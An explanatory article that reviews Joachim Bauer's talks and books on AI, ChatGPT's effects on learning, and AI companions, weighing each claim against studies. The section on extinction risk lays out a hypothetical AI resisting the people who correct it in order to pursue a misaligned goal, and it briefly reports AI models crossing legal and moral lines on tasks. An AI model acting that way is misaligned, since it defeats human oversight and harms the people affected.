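# Joachim Bauer on AI and the loss of reality: his interviews and talks since 2023

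## Who is Joachim Bauer, and what has he been telling audiences since 2023?

Joachim Bauer, born in Tübingen in 1951, is a German physician, neuroscientist and psychotherapist who since 2023 has written and lectured on how artificial intelligence (AI) and virtual worlds affect human relationships. He is a specialist in both internal medicine and psychiatry. According to Globart Academy's speaker profile, *Joachim Bauer*, he researched the genes of the immune system and later those of the brain, and the German Association for Biological Psychiatry gave him its Organon Prize for research he did partly at Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York. He spent many years at the University of Freiburg, and *Professor Dr. Joachim Bauer*, a record kept by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, lists him in the university hospital's clinic for psychosomatic medicine. He retired from Freiburg in 2017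 and is now a visiting professor at the International Psychoanalytic University Berlin and has a medical practice in the city. Before he turned to AI, he was known for popular books on empathy, including *Warum ich fühle, was du fühlst* ("Why I feel what you feel", 2005) and *Das empathische Gen* ("The empathic gene", 2021).

Those books, and most of what he says about AI, are based on an idea he calls resonance. Bauer (2025), in *Keynote Speech*, an address to a Berlin conference on electronic media and the visual arts, described resonance in two steps. The brain first reads another person's gaze, face, voice, posture and words. These signals then tend to produce the same feeling in the receiver, "to infect them, as it were". This happens quickly and mostly involuntarily, though the receiver has to be open to it, and it works both ways at once. Bauer holds that people cannot develop or stay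 healthy without resonance. If he is right, a technology that replaces other people does medical harm, which is why he feels entitled, as a doctor, to talk about chatbots.

### The dispatcher and the two trains

Bauer (2023) named his worry in the title of *Realitätsverlust* ("Loss of reality"), which Heyne published on 17 May 2023. By loss of reality he means that people withdraw their attention, and eventually their lives, from the physical world they share with others and put them into digital substitutes. He begins by noting that everyone drifts off now and then, out of boredom or pain, usually without consequence.

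Bauer tells of a railway dispatcher who, bored on a night shift, began playing a video game on his smartphone between four and five in the morning. Two trains collided and twelve people died. Bauer says the man's inner loss of reality led to a second, fatal one in the outside world, and he uses the episode as a metaphor for what is happening across Western societies.

He does not name the place, but the details match the collision at Bad Aibling in Bavaria on 9 February 2016. The core of the story is true. DW's *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time* (2016) reported that the dispatcher admitted to playing "Dragon Hunter 5" shortly before the crash and was sentenced to three and a half years in prison. But Bauer gets the hour wrong. The federal investigators' report, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2018), puts the collision at 06:47.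 It also identifies more than one cause. The dispatcher made several errors, and incomplete feedback from the signalling equipment, rules that were hard to apply and poor local regulations contributed to them.

In *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, the rail safety professor Jörn Pachl (2019) explains that the exit signal would not clear because the dispatcher had already let a train onto the single track from the other end. Distracted, the dispatcher mistook the blocked signal for a technical fault and overrode it. His control desk had no lamp to show which way the track was in use, although a 1984 directive had called for a retrofit on such lines. When he noticed his mistake, he pressed an emergency button that reached staff along the track but not the train drivers. Pachl does not doubt that the dispatcher was distracted, but he thinks distraction alone cannot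 explain the crash, and he criticizes the criminal proceedings for focusing on it.

Pachl observes that recent accidents caused by dispatchers' errors almost always happened at small, dull posts, because an underused mind wanders and then makes mistakes when it returns to the work. The dispatcher turned to the phone because the shift was empty. This supports Bauer on one point, since his account of why people leave reality is very similar. But Pachl proposes a different remedy, which is to give people enough to do.

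Bauer generalizes from this one morning to whole societies, with thinner evidence. He takes opioid use, violence and irrational politics in the United States as signs that people there can no longer bear real life, and he sees young Germans going the same way, into social media and games. He notes that players tell researchers that escaping a boring or burdensome reality is one of their main motives. His worry is partly political, because people who have withdrawn from the real world won't be there to help when it needs saving, ecologically and otherwise. He grants that digital products can enrich life as long as people use them as tools, but he objects that the change is presented as help. He repeatedly says that healthy people are helped to walk until they cannot walk, and then helped to think until they cannot think. In 2023 he was already using ChatGPT as his example of help with thinking.

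### Digital mysticism

In the book, Bauer compares technology companies to the medieval church. He uses the term "digital mysticism" for a belief in the promises of technology that works as belief in an afterlife once did. Most people in the Middle Ages were poor, had no rights and paid dues to nobles and monasteries. The church told them that this world was a vale of tears and that an endless, happy life would follow. Bauer says the church spread this story through stained glass for people who could not read, organ music, and the rosary, which he treats as a kind of device for home use. He sees indulgences, which believers bought to improve their standing in the next world, as the forerunner of purchases inside video games. He likens confession to the outflow of personal data, borrowing from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who called the smartphone a mobile confessional. In Bauer's account,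 both sides despise the body, the church because it was the seat of desire and the technologists because it falls ill and dies.

Bauer sees the Enlightenment as a gain in reality. People saw that nobles and clergy were made no differently from themselves, and that they could improve the world they lived in. He argues that digital mysticism threatens to reverse that gain.

This is rough history. It treats a thousand years of religious life as one long deception. Bauer only supposes that ordinary people had their minds elsewhere, but his examples are famous mystics such as Hildegard of Bingen and Meister Eckhart. The parallel with games is also looser than it looks, because a player who pays for a sword gets it the same evening, whereas people who bought indulgences could never check what they had bought.

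The comparison fits much better where the promise is immortality. Transhumanism is the view that technology should enhance human beings and may one day merge with them or transfer their minds to computers, which its adherents call mind uploading. Bauer describes the result as a heaven inside the computer. He also says that economic and political interests are behind it, and that the aim is to take people's money and steer the masses. The money is easy to trace in games and social media, where companies sell virtual goods, advertising and data, but nobody can sell mind uploading yet. The charge therefore has to be that transhumanism makes people more receptive to the products that do exist. That is a claim about motives, which the wealth of some believers does not prove.

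Bauer's second book on the subject, *Menschlichkeit in digitalen Zeiten* ("Humanity in digital times", 2026), has better material. It quotes at length from the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the investor Marc Andreessen published in 2023. Andreessen wants unregulated markets and faster growth, approves of wealth and fame as motives, and lists sustainability, tech ethics and risk management among his "enemies". He has a great deal of money in technology, and his manifesto sets out both the creed and the business interest. Bauer also traces an unattributed passage in it to the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later allied himself with Mussolini, and suggests that Andreessen had reasons to leave the name out. Bauer is wrong about the omission, because Andreessen names Marinetti at the end of the manifesto in a list of its "patron saints".

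By 2026 Bauer was speaking of a new "technicist religion" in Silicon Valley and had extended his criticism to its prophecies of doom. He now says the industry tries to impress people with warnings that AI could become conscious and wipe out humanity, as well as with promises of eternal life. In the 2025 keynote he said that talk of conscious machines serves to distract from the real problems. Perhaps it sometimes does, but showing that a warning is convenient for someone doesn't show whether it is correct.

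### Kurzweil, Bostrom, Chalmers and Harari

In 2023 Bauer named four people as believers in transhumanism: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who holds a senior post at Google, and three men he presents as philosophers, Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Yuval Harari. According to Bauer, all four call for the technological enhancement of human beings, describe the body as a machine that computers will simulate and replace, and see the future in virtual worlds. He also says that transhumanism's spokesmen see no future for the real Earth. His grouping overstates how much the four have in common.

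Kurzweil fits best. In the passages Bauer quotes in the later book, Kurzweil wants to rebuild our bodies, above all our brains, and expects that the self will one day survive without the body. But he hasn't given up on the Earth. Bauer, who plainly likes him, reports in the same chapter that Kurzweil supports the United Nations' development goals and finds meaning in family, friends and art.

Bauer reads the possibilities Chalmers raises as predictions. He quotes Chalmers's statement that there is no general reason why a digital system could not be conscious, which is a claim about what is possible. In another passage, Chalmers asks the reader to choose between a wretched life on a ruined planet in 2095 and a virtual one. Bauer takes this as proof that Chalmers expects the apocalypse soon, but it reads like a thought experiment. Chalmers also argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that we cannot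 rule out that our own world is a simulation, but Bauer presents him as saying that it is one.

Bostrom is a transhumanist who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2003 simulation argument is weaker than Bauer's version of it. It concludes only that at least one of three statements is true, one of which is that we live in a simulation. His most widely read book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is mostly a warning.

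Harari should not be on the list. He is a historian, and in *Homo Deus* he describes organisms as algorithms and data as a new religion, but he presents these as ideas on the rise and ends the book by asking whether they are true. He is also closer to Bauer than to Kurzweil on the dangers of AI. In March 2023, two months before *Realitätsverlust* appeared, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.

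### Talks and broadcasts

Bauer has presented the argument at festivals, conferences, professional bodies and church academies. The earliest of these talks seems to be a lecture at Heidelberg's international science festival, announced in DAI Heidelberg's *Joachim Bauer*. The announcement is undated, but 2023 is likely because the lecture shares its subject with *Realitätsverlust* and the latest event in the announcement's biography of Bauer is from 2022. In the lecture, Bauer aimed to debunk the promise of uploaded minds, and the announcement quotes him as saying, "Humans do not derive their value from cognitive miracle performances, but from themselves."

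Three other talks and broadcasts accompany the 2026 book. The slides for Bauer's *Psychische Gesundheit in digitalen Zeiten* ("Mental health in digital times") introduce him to school psychologists. ORF Radio Vorarlberg's *Joachim Bauer*, an episode of the Austrian station's Saturday programme *Focus*, has the same title as the book. Evangelische Akademie Bad Boll's *Verlernen wir gerade, Mensch zu sein?* ("Are we unlearning how to be human?") is a podcast of a lecture he gave at a Protestant academy in south-western Germany.

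| Date | Occasion and host | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2023 | Lecture, Geist Heidelberg festival, DAI Heidelberg | Ticket-buying public | Smartphones, social media, gaming, transhumanism |
| 2025 | Keynote, EVA Berlin conference, Bauer | People working in electronic media and visual arts | Resonance, social media, AI and art, chatbots |
| 2026 | Talk, school psychology section of the German psychologists' association, Bauer | School psychologists | Mental health in digital times |
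| Undated, probably 2026 | *Focus*, presenter Marion Flatz-Mäser, ORF Radio Vorarlberg | Radio listeners | The 2026 book |
| 2026, online since 14 October | Lecture, Michaelisakademie, introduced by academy director Dietmar Merz, Evangelische Akademie Bad Boll | Academy guests | Social media, AI, how to preserve empathy and responsibility |

This record of Bauer's interviews and talks is incomplete and includes no radio or newspaper interview from 2023 or 2024. Bauer also addresses subjects other than AI. His opening chapter in the volume from the Kortizes institute's 2025 symposium explains how early contact with caregivers shapes the brain networks that hold our picture of ourselves. Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Wer bin ich* reviewed the volume on 2 December 2026.

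### From the metaverse to chatbots

Bauer's view of where people go when they leave reality has changed since 2023. At that time, he thought they would end up in the metaverse, a virtual world. He said the big technology companies planned for all of life, including work and friendships, to take place there soon, and he wrote that the metaverse was about to break through.

Work, leisure and friendship have not moved together into one virtual place, though millions of people still spend their evenings in online games. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to signal its commitment to the metaverse, but its division for virtual and augmented reality lost more than 17 billion dollars in 2024 alone. In January 2026 the company cut jobs there and shifted money towards wearables such as smart glasses. Bauer had correctly described Meta's goal but wrongly expected the company to achieve it. In his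 2025 keynote, he still named the metaverse as the vision of Silicon Valley's masterminds and told his listeners that congresses like theirs would take place in it.

The 2026 book mentions the word in passing, in a list with social media, video games and chatbots, and focuses mainly on chatbots. Bauer now describes the change in two steps. First, people let technology companies supervise all their communication with one another, which he calls "betreutes Kommunizieren", roughly "assisted communicating", after the German term for assisted living. Then, quite recently, the companies began to replace the person at the other end with a program. Some of these programs are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and write pupils' homework and professors' grant applications. Others are AI companions, chatbots that serve as a friend, lover or therapist, with a voice, age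 and character the user picks.

A machine that answers in a warm voice fits Bauer's theory better than the metaverse did, because it appeals directly to people's need for resonance, which he had been writing about since 2005. A headset draws a person's attention away from the room, but so does a novel. People can also use the talking machine in their own kitchen without putting on any equipment.

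## What does he say ChatGPT does to thinking and learning?

In the 2025 keynote, Bauer explained to people from the visual arts how a talking machine works. It can't perceive the world, so someone has to feed it texts, recordings or pictures in digital form. The machine breaks these into small pieces called tokens, which in a text are words or parts of words. The tokens pass from an input layer through several "hidden layers" to an output layer. According to Bauer, each layer consists of chips, and every chip is connected to all the chips in the next layer, so he calls the stack a "digital lasagne". The machine stores which tokens belong together and which follow which, and assembles something new from them when a user asks. If it has taken in enough Shakespeare, it can produce a sonnet in his style.

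Much of this is right, including the tokens, the layers and the role of probability, but a layer is a set of calculations, not a chip. It multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers called weights and passes the results on. One chip can work through all the layers in turn, and a big model may spread a single layer over many chips.

In his 2026 book, Bauer no longer describes the layers as chips but as computing nodes. He makes a new mistake, however, by writing that the designers set the weights. The designers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and training produces the weights. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Because engineers don't pick the weights themselves,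 they know much less about what the weights do, so Bauer is largely right to call the hidden layers a black box even for the people who build them. In an interview with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, the Bremen computer scientist Rolf Drechsler likewise says that such networks learn patterns from billions of data points and that their decisions are hard to trace.

The idea that the machine stores what follows what is also too simple. Spitzer (2025), a psychiatrist in Ulm who shares Bauer's worries about schools, explains in the editorial *KI in der Schule* that a basic language model is just a table of probabilities for what comes next. Large language models also have a mechanism called self-attention, which weighs the context. If someone pours water from a pitcher into a cup "until it was full", "it" is the cup, but if the last word is "empty", "it" is the pitcher. No table could list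 every possible sentence, so the model has to work out the probabilities afresh each time.

### Is it only reassembling?

Bauer's "reassembly" is badly out of date as a description of what these systems can do, though it is true of any text in the sense that every book rearranges letters. hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report on an October symposium in Nuremberg, opens with an AI that solves hundreds of the hardest mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and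 Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had written such a proof before, so the model could not have found it in its training texts.

After a model has learned to imitate texts, developers now train it further by rewarding correct answers. This training can teach it methods that no author had written down.

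These results came after the keynote, and they don't refute everything Bauer says about the limits of AI. In the 2026 book he cites Yann LeCun, until recently head of AI research at Meta, for the view that AI has no knowledge of the world and does not understand it. LeCun is mainly thinking of knowledge about the physical world, such as a toddler's knowledge that a pushed cup will fall, which a proof about prime numbers doesn't test.

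### Answers without sources

In 2023 Bauer complained that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were answering millions of people's questions although nobody could check whether the answers were true or which sources they relied on. That was a fair description of ChatGPT, which produced its answers from its weights and usually had no document to cite.

OpenAI added web search with source links to ChatGPT in October 2024, and other chatbots have similar functions. Users can now check many answers, but a linked page may not support the sentence next to it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found serious problems with sources in 31 percent of about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, which journalists from 22 broadcasters had assessed. Models have improved since then, but in August 2026 Drechsler was still warning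 about books and scientific references that a model had made up.

Users can now often check an AI answer's sources through links, which was impossible in 2023, but many young people don't. According to bildungsklick's *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), a press release on Germany's annual survey of young people's media use, one in four reads only the AI answer when using a search engine.

By 2026 Bauer's complaint had changed to say that answers are sometimes wrong because the training texts vary in quality, and that on questions of values the models reflect the thinking of their makers in Silicon Valley. He writes that it came to light only recently that companies deliberately give their models ideological positions. Some of this was never secret, because since 2024 OpenAI has published a long document on how its models should behave, including on controversial topics. But it is still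 a problem that a few companies make these choices for everyone else.

### Use it or lose it

Bauer's main objection to ChatGPT, which would apply even if it never made a mistake, is that people will get help with thinking until they can no longer think. He gave this warning in 2023, and in the keynote he added a mechanism, "use it or lose it", which he called the basic rule of neuroscience. Researchers on ageing have told people for years to use their brains to prevent dementia, he said, yet people find it convenient to let AI take over their independent thinking "on a broad front".

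In the 2026 book, Bauer applies the rule to school. He says that when a study finds AI writes better essays than pupils, people celebrate it as a triumph and take it as a reason to use AI in the classroom. But pupils write essays to learn to form and express their own thoughts, he argues, not to win the Nobel Prize in Literature, just as they don't do sums to solve the open problems of mathematics.

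This is his best argument about AI and learning because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. A fourteen-year-old would still have to learn to solve an equation even if a computer could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Spitzer makes the same case by pointing out that nobody "integrates" cars into PE lessons. He adds that writing a thought down is a form of thinking, so pupils who let ChatGPT write for them do less of the thinking themselves. In 2023 the scientific commission that advises Germany's education ministers said that language models have a particular potential to stimulate pupils' thinking. Spitzer objects that it gave no grounds for this and that one would expect the opposite.

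The comparison with exercise is weak in one respect. A car does all of the moving, but a chatbot does only as much of the thinking as the pupil asks it to, so whether AI makes pupils think less depends on how they use it. A pupil who has it write an essay on the French Revolution practises nothing, while one who writes the essay and then asks the chatbot for the essay's three weakest points may well practise more than before.

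### Do most pupils have AI write their work?

Bauer told the Berlin conference that most pupils and students now have AI write their work, and that pupils use smartwatches in class tests when smartphones aren't allowed. He gave no source for either claim.

The first claim was too strong for German schools in 2025. In *Knapp ein Viertel der Schüler macht Hausaufgaben meist mit KI* (2025), a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 23 percent of pupils admitted that they hardly did their own homework any more and let an AI do it. Some pupils were probably too embarrassed to say so, but even twice that figure would not be a majority. In the same survey, 44 percent wanted a ban on AI for homework.

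The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that most pupils use AI for schoolwork. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, analysed the 2025 round of the JIM survey and found that homework and learning were the main reasons for using AI. Half of the young people used ChatGPT at least several times a week. The newest round, published on 13 November 2026, covered 1,200 people aged 12 to 19. LKZ's *KI, Messenger oder Bücher* (2026) reports that 47 percent of them regularly use AI to look for information, eight points more than before. More than 80 percent see chatbots as a kind of search engine, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Als Lernhilfe oder Freundin* (2026). In a separate survey, reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026), almost all pupils aged 16 to 19 used AI, including for homework.

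But "for homework" can mean anything from asking what a word means to handing in a finished essay. In a British survey of 1,041 undergraduates that Spitzer cites, 92 percent used AI, and just under 20 percent had put AI-generated text directly into their work. A smaller survey at Harvard in 2024 is closer to what Bauer describes, since more than half used AI for writing essays.

In the 2026 book, Bauer makes the more careful claim that most pupils already use language models to do their homework. This fits the German surveys well.

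He also wrote in 2023 that a frightening number of young people were again approaching illiteracy. bildungsklick's *JIM-Studie 2026* (2026), a statement from a teachers' association, reports that only a third of 12- and 13-year-olds regularly read books in their free time, whereas almost half did the year before. Spitzer reports that about 15 percent of ninth-graders missed the minimum standard in reading, some six percentage points more than in 2015. The ninth-graders were tested in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't have caused that increase.

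### What happened in the experiments

Bauer writes in 2026 that people who use AI to help with mental work "demonstrably" reduce their brain activity, and that pupils who use it for essays or sums learn markedly less than those who don't. Experiments support both claims, but they also limit what he can conclude.

The best-known evidence on brain activity comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, an episode of the podcast StarTalk, the lead researcher describes how students wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or without either. In the paper *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues report on 54 participants from the Boston area, who each wrote three essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were least coordinated.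 After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not quote correctly from what they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session and swapped methods. Those who had used ChatGPT before and now wrote unaided showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers. Lack of practice is at least as likely an explanation as the lasting damage some readers inferred, because the practised writers had already done the task unaided three times and the others were doing so for the first time.

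More brain activity during a task may mean more training, but less activity doesn't necessarily mean that a person's abilities will decline. An expert in the Swiss press article *Wie die künstliche Intelligenz das Denken verändert* notes that writing by hand takes more brain activity than typing, yet hardly anyone would give up the keyboard for that reason. The expert has no doubt that AI will change thinking, as writing once did.

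An exam without AI is a better measure of what pupils have learned than a brain recording. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four maths sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give hints but not the solution, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127 percent. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, and didn't notice that they had learned less. The pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

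So the ordinary chatbot improved results at once but led to less learning afterwards, as Bauer says. But giving the same model different instructions almost removed the harm, and his general statement about AI support leaves out this exception.

In other trials, pupils and students learned more with AI. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in a good interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor. The teachers had written the solutions into the tutor and told it to go one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria where secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The pupils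 did clearly better on a written test than a comparison group, but that group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours and the teacher.

Adults who are learning something new can have the same problem as the Turkish pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers work with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did much better than people who had the code written for them. Anthropic, which sells such assistants, published this study, and that does not fit well with Bauer's picture of an industry that only spreads good news.

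### Losing a skill and never learning it

Bauer calls all of this de-skilling, which he translates as "creeping stupefaction". De-skilling means losing an ability one already has. Researchers at the University of Tübingen use the term "skill-skipping" for never acquiring the basic skill at all. The experiments in schools are about skill-skipping, which is probably the more serious problem for children, because a pupil who has never learned to build an argument can't return to an earlier skill as an adult who has stopped writing can. Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, whom the Swiss article also quotes, considers ChatGPT highly problematic where critical thinking has not yet developed.

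Evidence of de-skilling in the strict sense is scarce, and the most striking case comes from medicine, Bauer's own profession. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 percent before its introduction to 22 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed in those months, but the result fits "use it or lose it".

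Bauer has no such evidence that this raises the risk of dementia. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and dementia usually develops over decades. The experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, and most of the participants were young, so the results cannot show whether a loss persists, whether people recover when they stop using the tool, or what happens to their brains in old age. Research on older technology has so far found no sign of the effect. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used computers, smartphones and the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment. That link may exist because people with failing memories give up their devices, and using a search engine is different from having an essay written. Still, Bauer presents the risk as if it followed from a rule, though nobody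 has yet observed it.

Young people report both benefits and drawbacks. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 teenagers, of whom 68 percent used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* adds that 66 percent of those who use AI say it helps them understand the work. But 38 percent say they have fewer ideas of their own because of it, and 39 percent feel they are missing out on learning. These self-reports are weak evidence, since the Turkish pupils misjudged their own progress.

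German education researchers have drawn a narrower conclusion than Bauer's. *KI in der Bildung* (2026), a study from Vodafone's corporate foundation, the Vodafone Stiftung, warns that unreflective use of general chatbots can cause de-skilling, and recommends that pupils use AI in ways that also train them to manage their own learning. This conclusion fits the Turkish experiment better than a general warning against help from machines does.

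### Extinction as a threat story

Bauer dismisses the warning that a conscious AI could wipe out humanity as a story spread by AI's makers. He has a point about who spreads it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. hpd also suspects that the big companies' calls for regulation are motivated more by strategy than by altruism.

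The serious version of the argument rests on the assumption that companies will build systems that pursue goals over long periods and plan better than people do. Training may give such a system a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and they may not notice, because they can't read the weights. Having more resources and not being switched off helps with almost any goal. A system that plans well enough could therefore work against the people who try to correct it, whether or not it is conscious. Bauer supplies one of the premises when he calls these models a black box to their own designers.

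One can challenge this argument on other grounds, such as by doubting that AI systems will have such stable goals or that people will give them enough power. There are small signs in its favour, and they don't depend on AI models being conscious. hpd also notes that AI models carrying out everyday tasks find methods that cross legal and moral lines.

People outside the AI companies also spread the warning. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI research, signed the 2023 statement too. He criticizes the companies for racing one another, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit organization to develop safer systems. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to profit from the idea, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

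In contrast to the extinction story, Bauer names four "real dangers" and gives each its own section in the book: the disappearance of personal responsibility, energy and water use, the transformation of work, and the "theft" of copyrights. He had already discussed copyright in Berlin, where he said that manufacturers had simply disregarded the rights to many of the works they fed to their systems. He is not troubled when a painter such as David Hockney trains an AI on his own pictures, and calls the result a hybrid of art and technology. He considers it debatable whether users who generate pictures from other people's work are making art at all.

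The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. None of this makes extinction less likely, and a government can deal with both power stations and dangerous models at the same time. The first danger on his list is also close to the one he dismisses, since people who leave more and more decisions to machines will find it harder to take those decisions back.

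## Why does he object to AI companions, and does the research support him?

Bauer's case against AI companions starts from the biological claim that people need resonance from other people to stay healthy. He adds that people become attached to chatbots even when they know they are talking to software, that the software feels nothing in return, and that the companies selling it make money from the attachment. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

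### Resonance and mirror neurons

In the 2025 keynote, Bauer described resonance as having two steps, recognizing what another person feels and then starting to feel it too. When a friend sits down with slumped shoulders and a flat voice, most people recognize that he is sad, and a moment later their own mood drops. Either step can happen without the other. A con man reads people well without sharing their feelings, and a newborn may cry because another baby is crying, without understanding why. Bauer added that the brain networks people use to think about themselves are also active when they think about someone close to them. He thinks this overlap is why people can see things from another person's point of view.

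In the keynote, Bauer attributes all this to "special neuronal systems". The subtitle of his 2005 book referred more specifically to the secret of mirror neurons, which are cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma discovered them in macaques in the early 1990s, and popular writers soon used them to explain empathy, language and much else.

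Roy Mukamel and colleagues (2010) recorded from single cells in 21 epilepsy patients and found some that responded both when patients performed an action and when they saw it performed, so humans have mirror neurons too. Researchers disagree about what these cells explain. Gregory Hickok (2009) pointed out that people who can no longer perform an action after brain damage can often still understand it. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, concluded that the brain areas involved help people copy movements and tell one kind of grip from another, but do not directly help them work out what someone intends.

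Sharing someone's feeling is also different from mirroring their grip. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) put 16 women in a scanner and gave painful shocks either to them or to their partners beside them. Parts of the brain's pain network responded in both cases. The scanner shows activity in brain regions, not individual cells, so this doesn't prove that the same neurons responded. Bauer's claim that feelings spread between people is well supported. Mirror neurons are a doubtful explanation, but his argument about chatbots doesn't depend on them.

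There is good evidence that people need other people. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2010) combined 148 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found that people with stronger social ties were about 50 percent more likely to survive the period studied. Part of this difference may arise because illness isolates people. In an experiment in Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 small children from orphanages either to foster families or to continued institutional care, and the fostered children later had clearly higher IQs.

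But the foster families gave the children much more than quick exchanges of looks and voices, including food, play and the same caregivers every day. In 2023 Bauer said that people need the physical presence of others to stay healthy in mind and body. That is a stronger claim than saying they need resonance, and it would mean that a daily phone call could not fully replace a visit.

### Knowing that it is software

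Bauer told his Berlin audience that users bond with chatbots even when they know the feelings are simulated. In the 2026 book, he adds that a program's occasional friendly reminders that it is "only" software don't help, because the user's feeling of being in a relationship with a living being is stronger and "people cannot help it."

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program he wrote that turned users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

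Psychologists have an explanation for why people become attached to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine. According to attachment theory, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarizes it, people become attached to a partner they experience as safe and reliable. A chatbot is available day and night at little or no cost, and it never gets annoyed when a user repeats a question.

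The clearest examples come from Replika, a companion app. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed its users' Reddit posts. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports, these users found the bot understanding and always present, and felt intense loss when the company changed it or ended the relationship. Only software can have its character changed overnight by a company, so these users could hardly have forgotten what they were talking to. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people chatting with AI companions, one participant said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Knowing what it was didn't stop this person from confiding in it, but it made the experience sadder. Reminding someone who has nobody else that they are talking to an AI could have the same effect.

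Still, knowing that a companion is a chatbot makes more difference than Bauer allows. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) reports two online studies in which people sometimes felt closer to a chatbot than to a human partner, but mainly when they did not know it was a chatbot. These were first encounters, whereas Bauer is talking about what happens as people use a companion longer and more intensely. The studies therefore don't settle whether a reminder works after three months, but they do show that people can resist feeling close to a chatbot to some extent.

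People who have others to talk to can also become attached to chatbots. The social psychologist Jessica Szczuka says in chrismon's *Warum verlieben sich Menschen in eine Künstliche Intelligenz?* that loneliness is not the main reason people enter a romance with a chatbot. That fits Bauer's view that everyone needs resonance.

### Does it matter that the machine feels nothing?

In Berlin, Bauer called the relationship asymmetrical because a person with feelings bonds with a machine that simulates feeling perfectly but "in fact feels nothing". He said the machine has no "I" and no self, and does not know what it is doing.

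Bauer objects to AI companions because he holds that thinking, feeling and consciousness depend on having a living body, a thesis known as embodiment. In the 2026 book, he writes that consciousness and intelligence developed in living beings and make no sense without a living body, and that we think and feel in the whole body, not just the brain. The Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs defends a similar "humanism of embodiment". In *Verteidigung des Menschen*, the slides for his talk, Fuchs (2024) attacks the idea that the mind is software that could run on any hardware.

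That picture comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Pain, on this view, is the state that damage causes and that makes a creature want it to stop. David Chalmers, whom Bauer quotes and rejects, supports functionalism with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace someone's nerve cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, and the person still talks and behaves as before. It would be odd if a single chip switched off all experience, or if experience slowly faded while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that the experience would stay.

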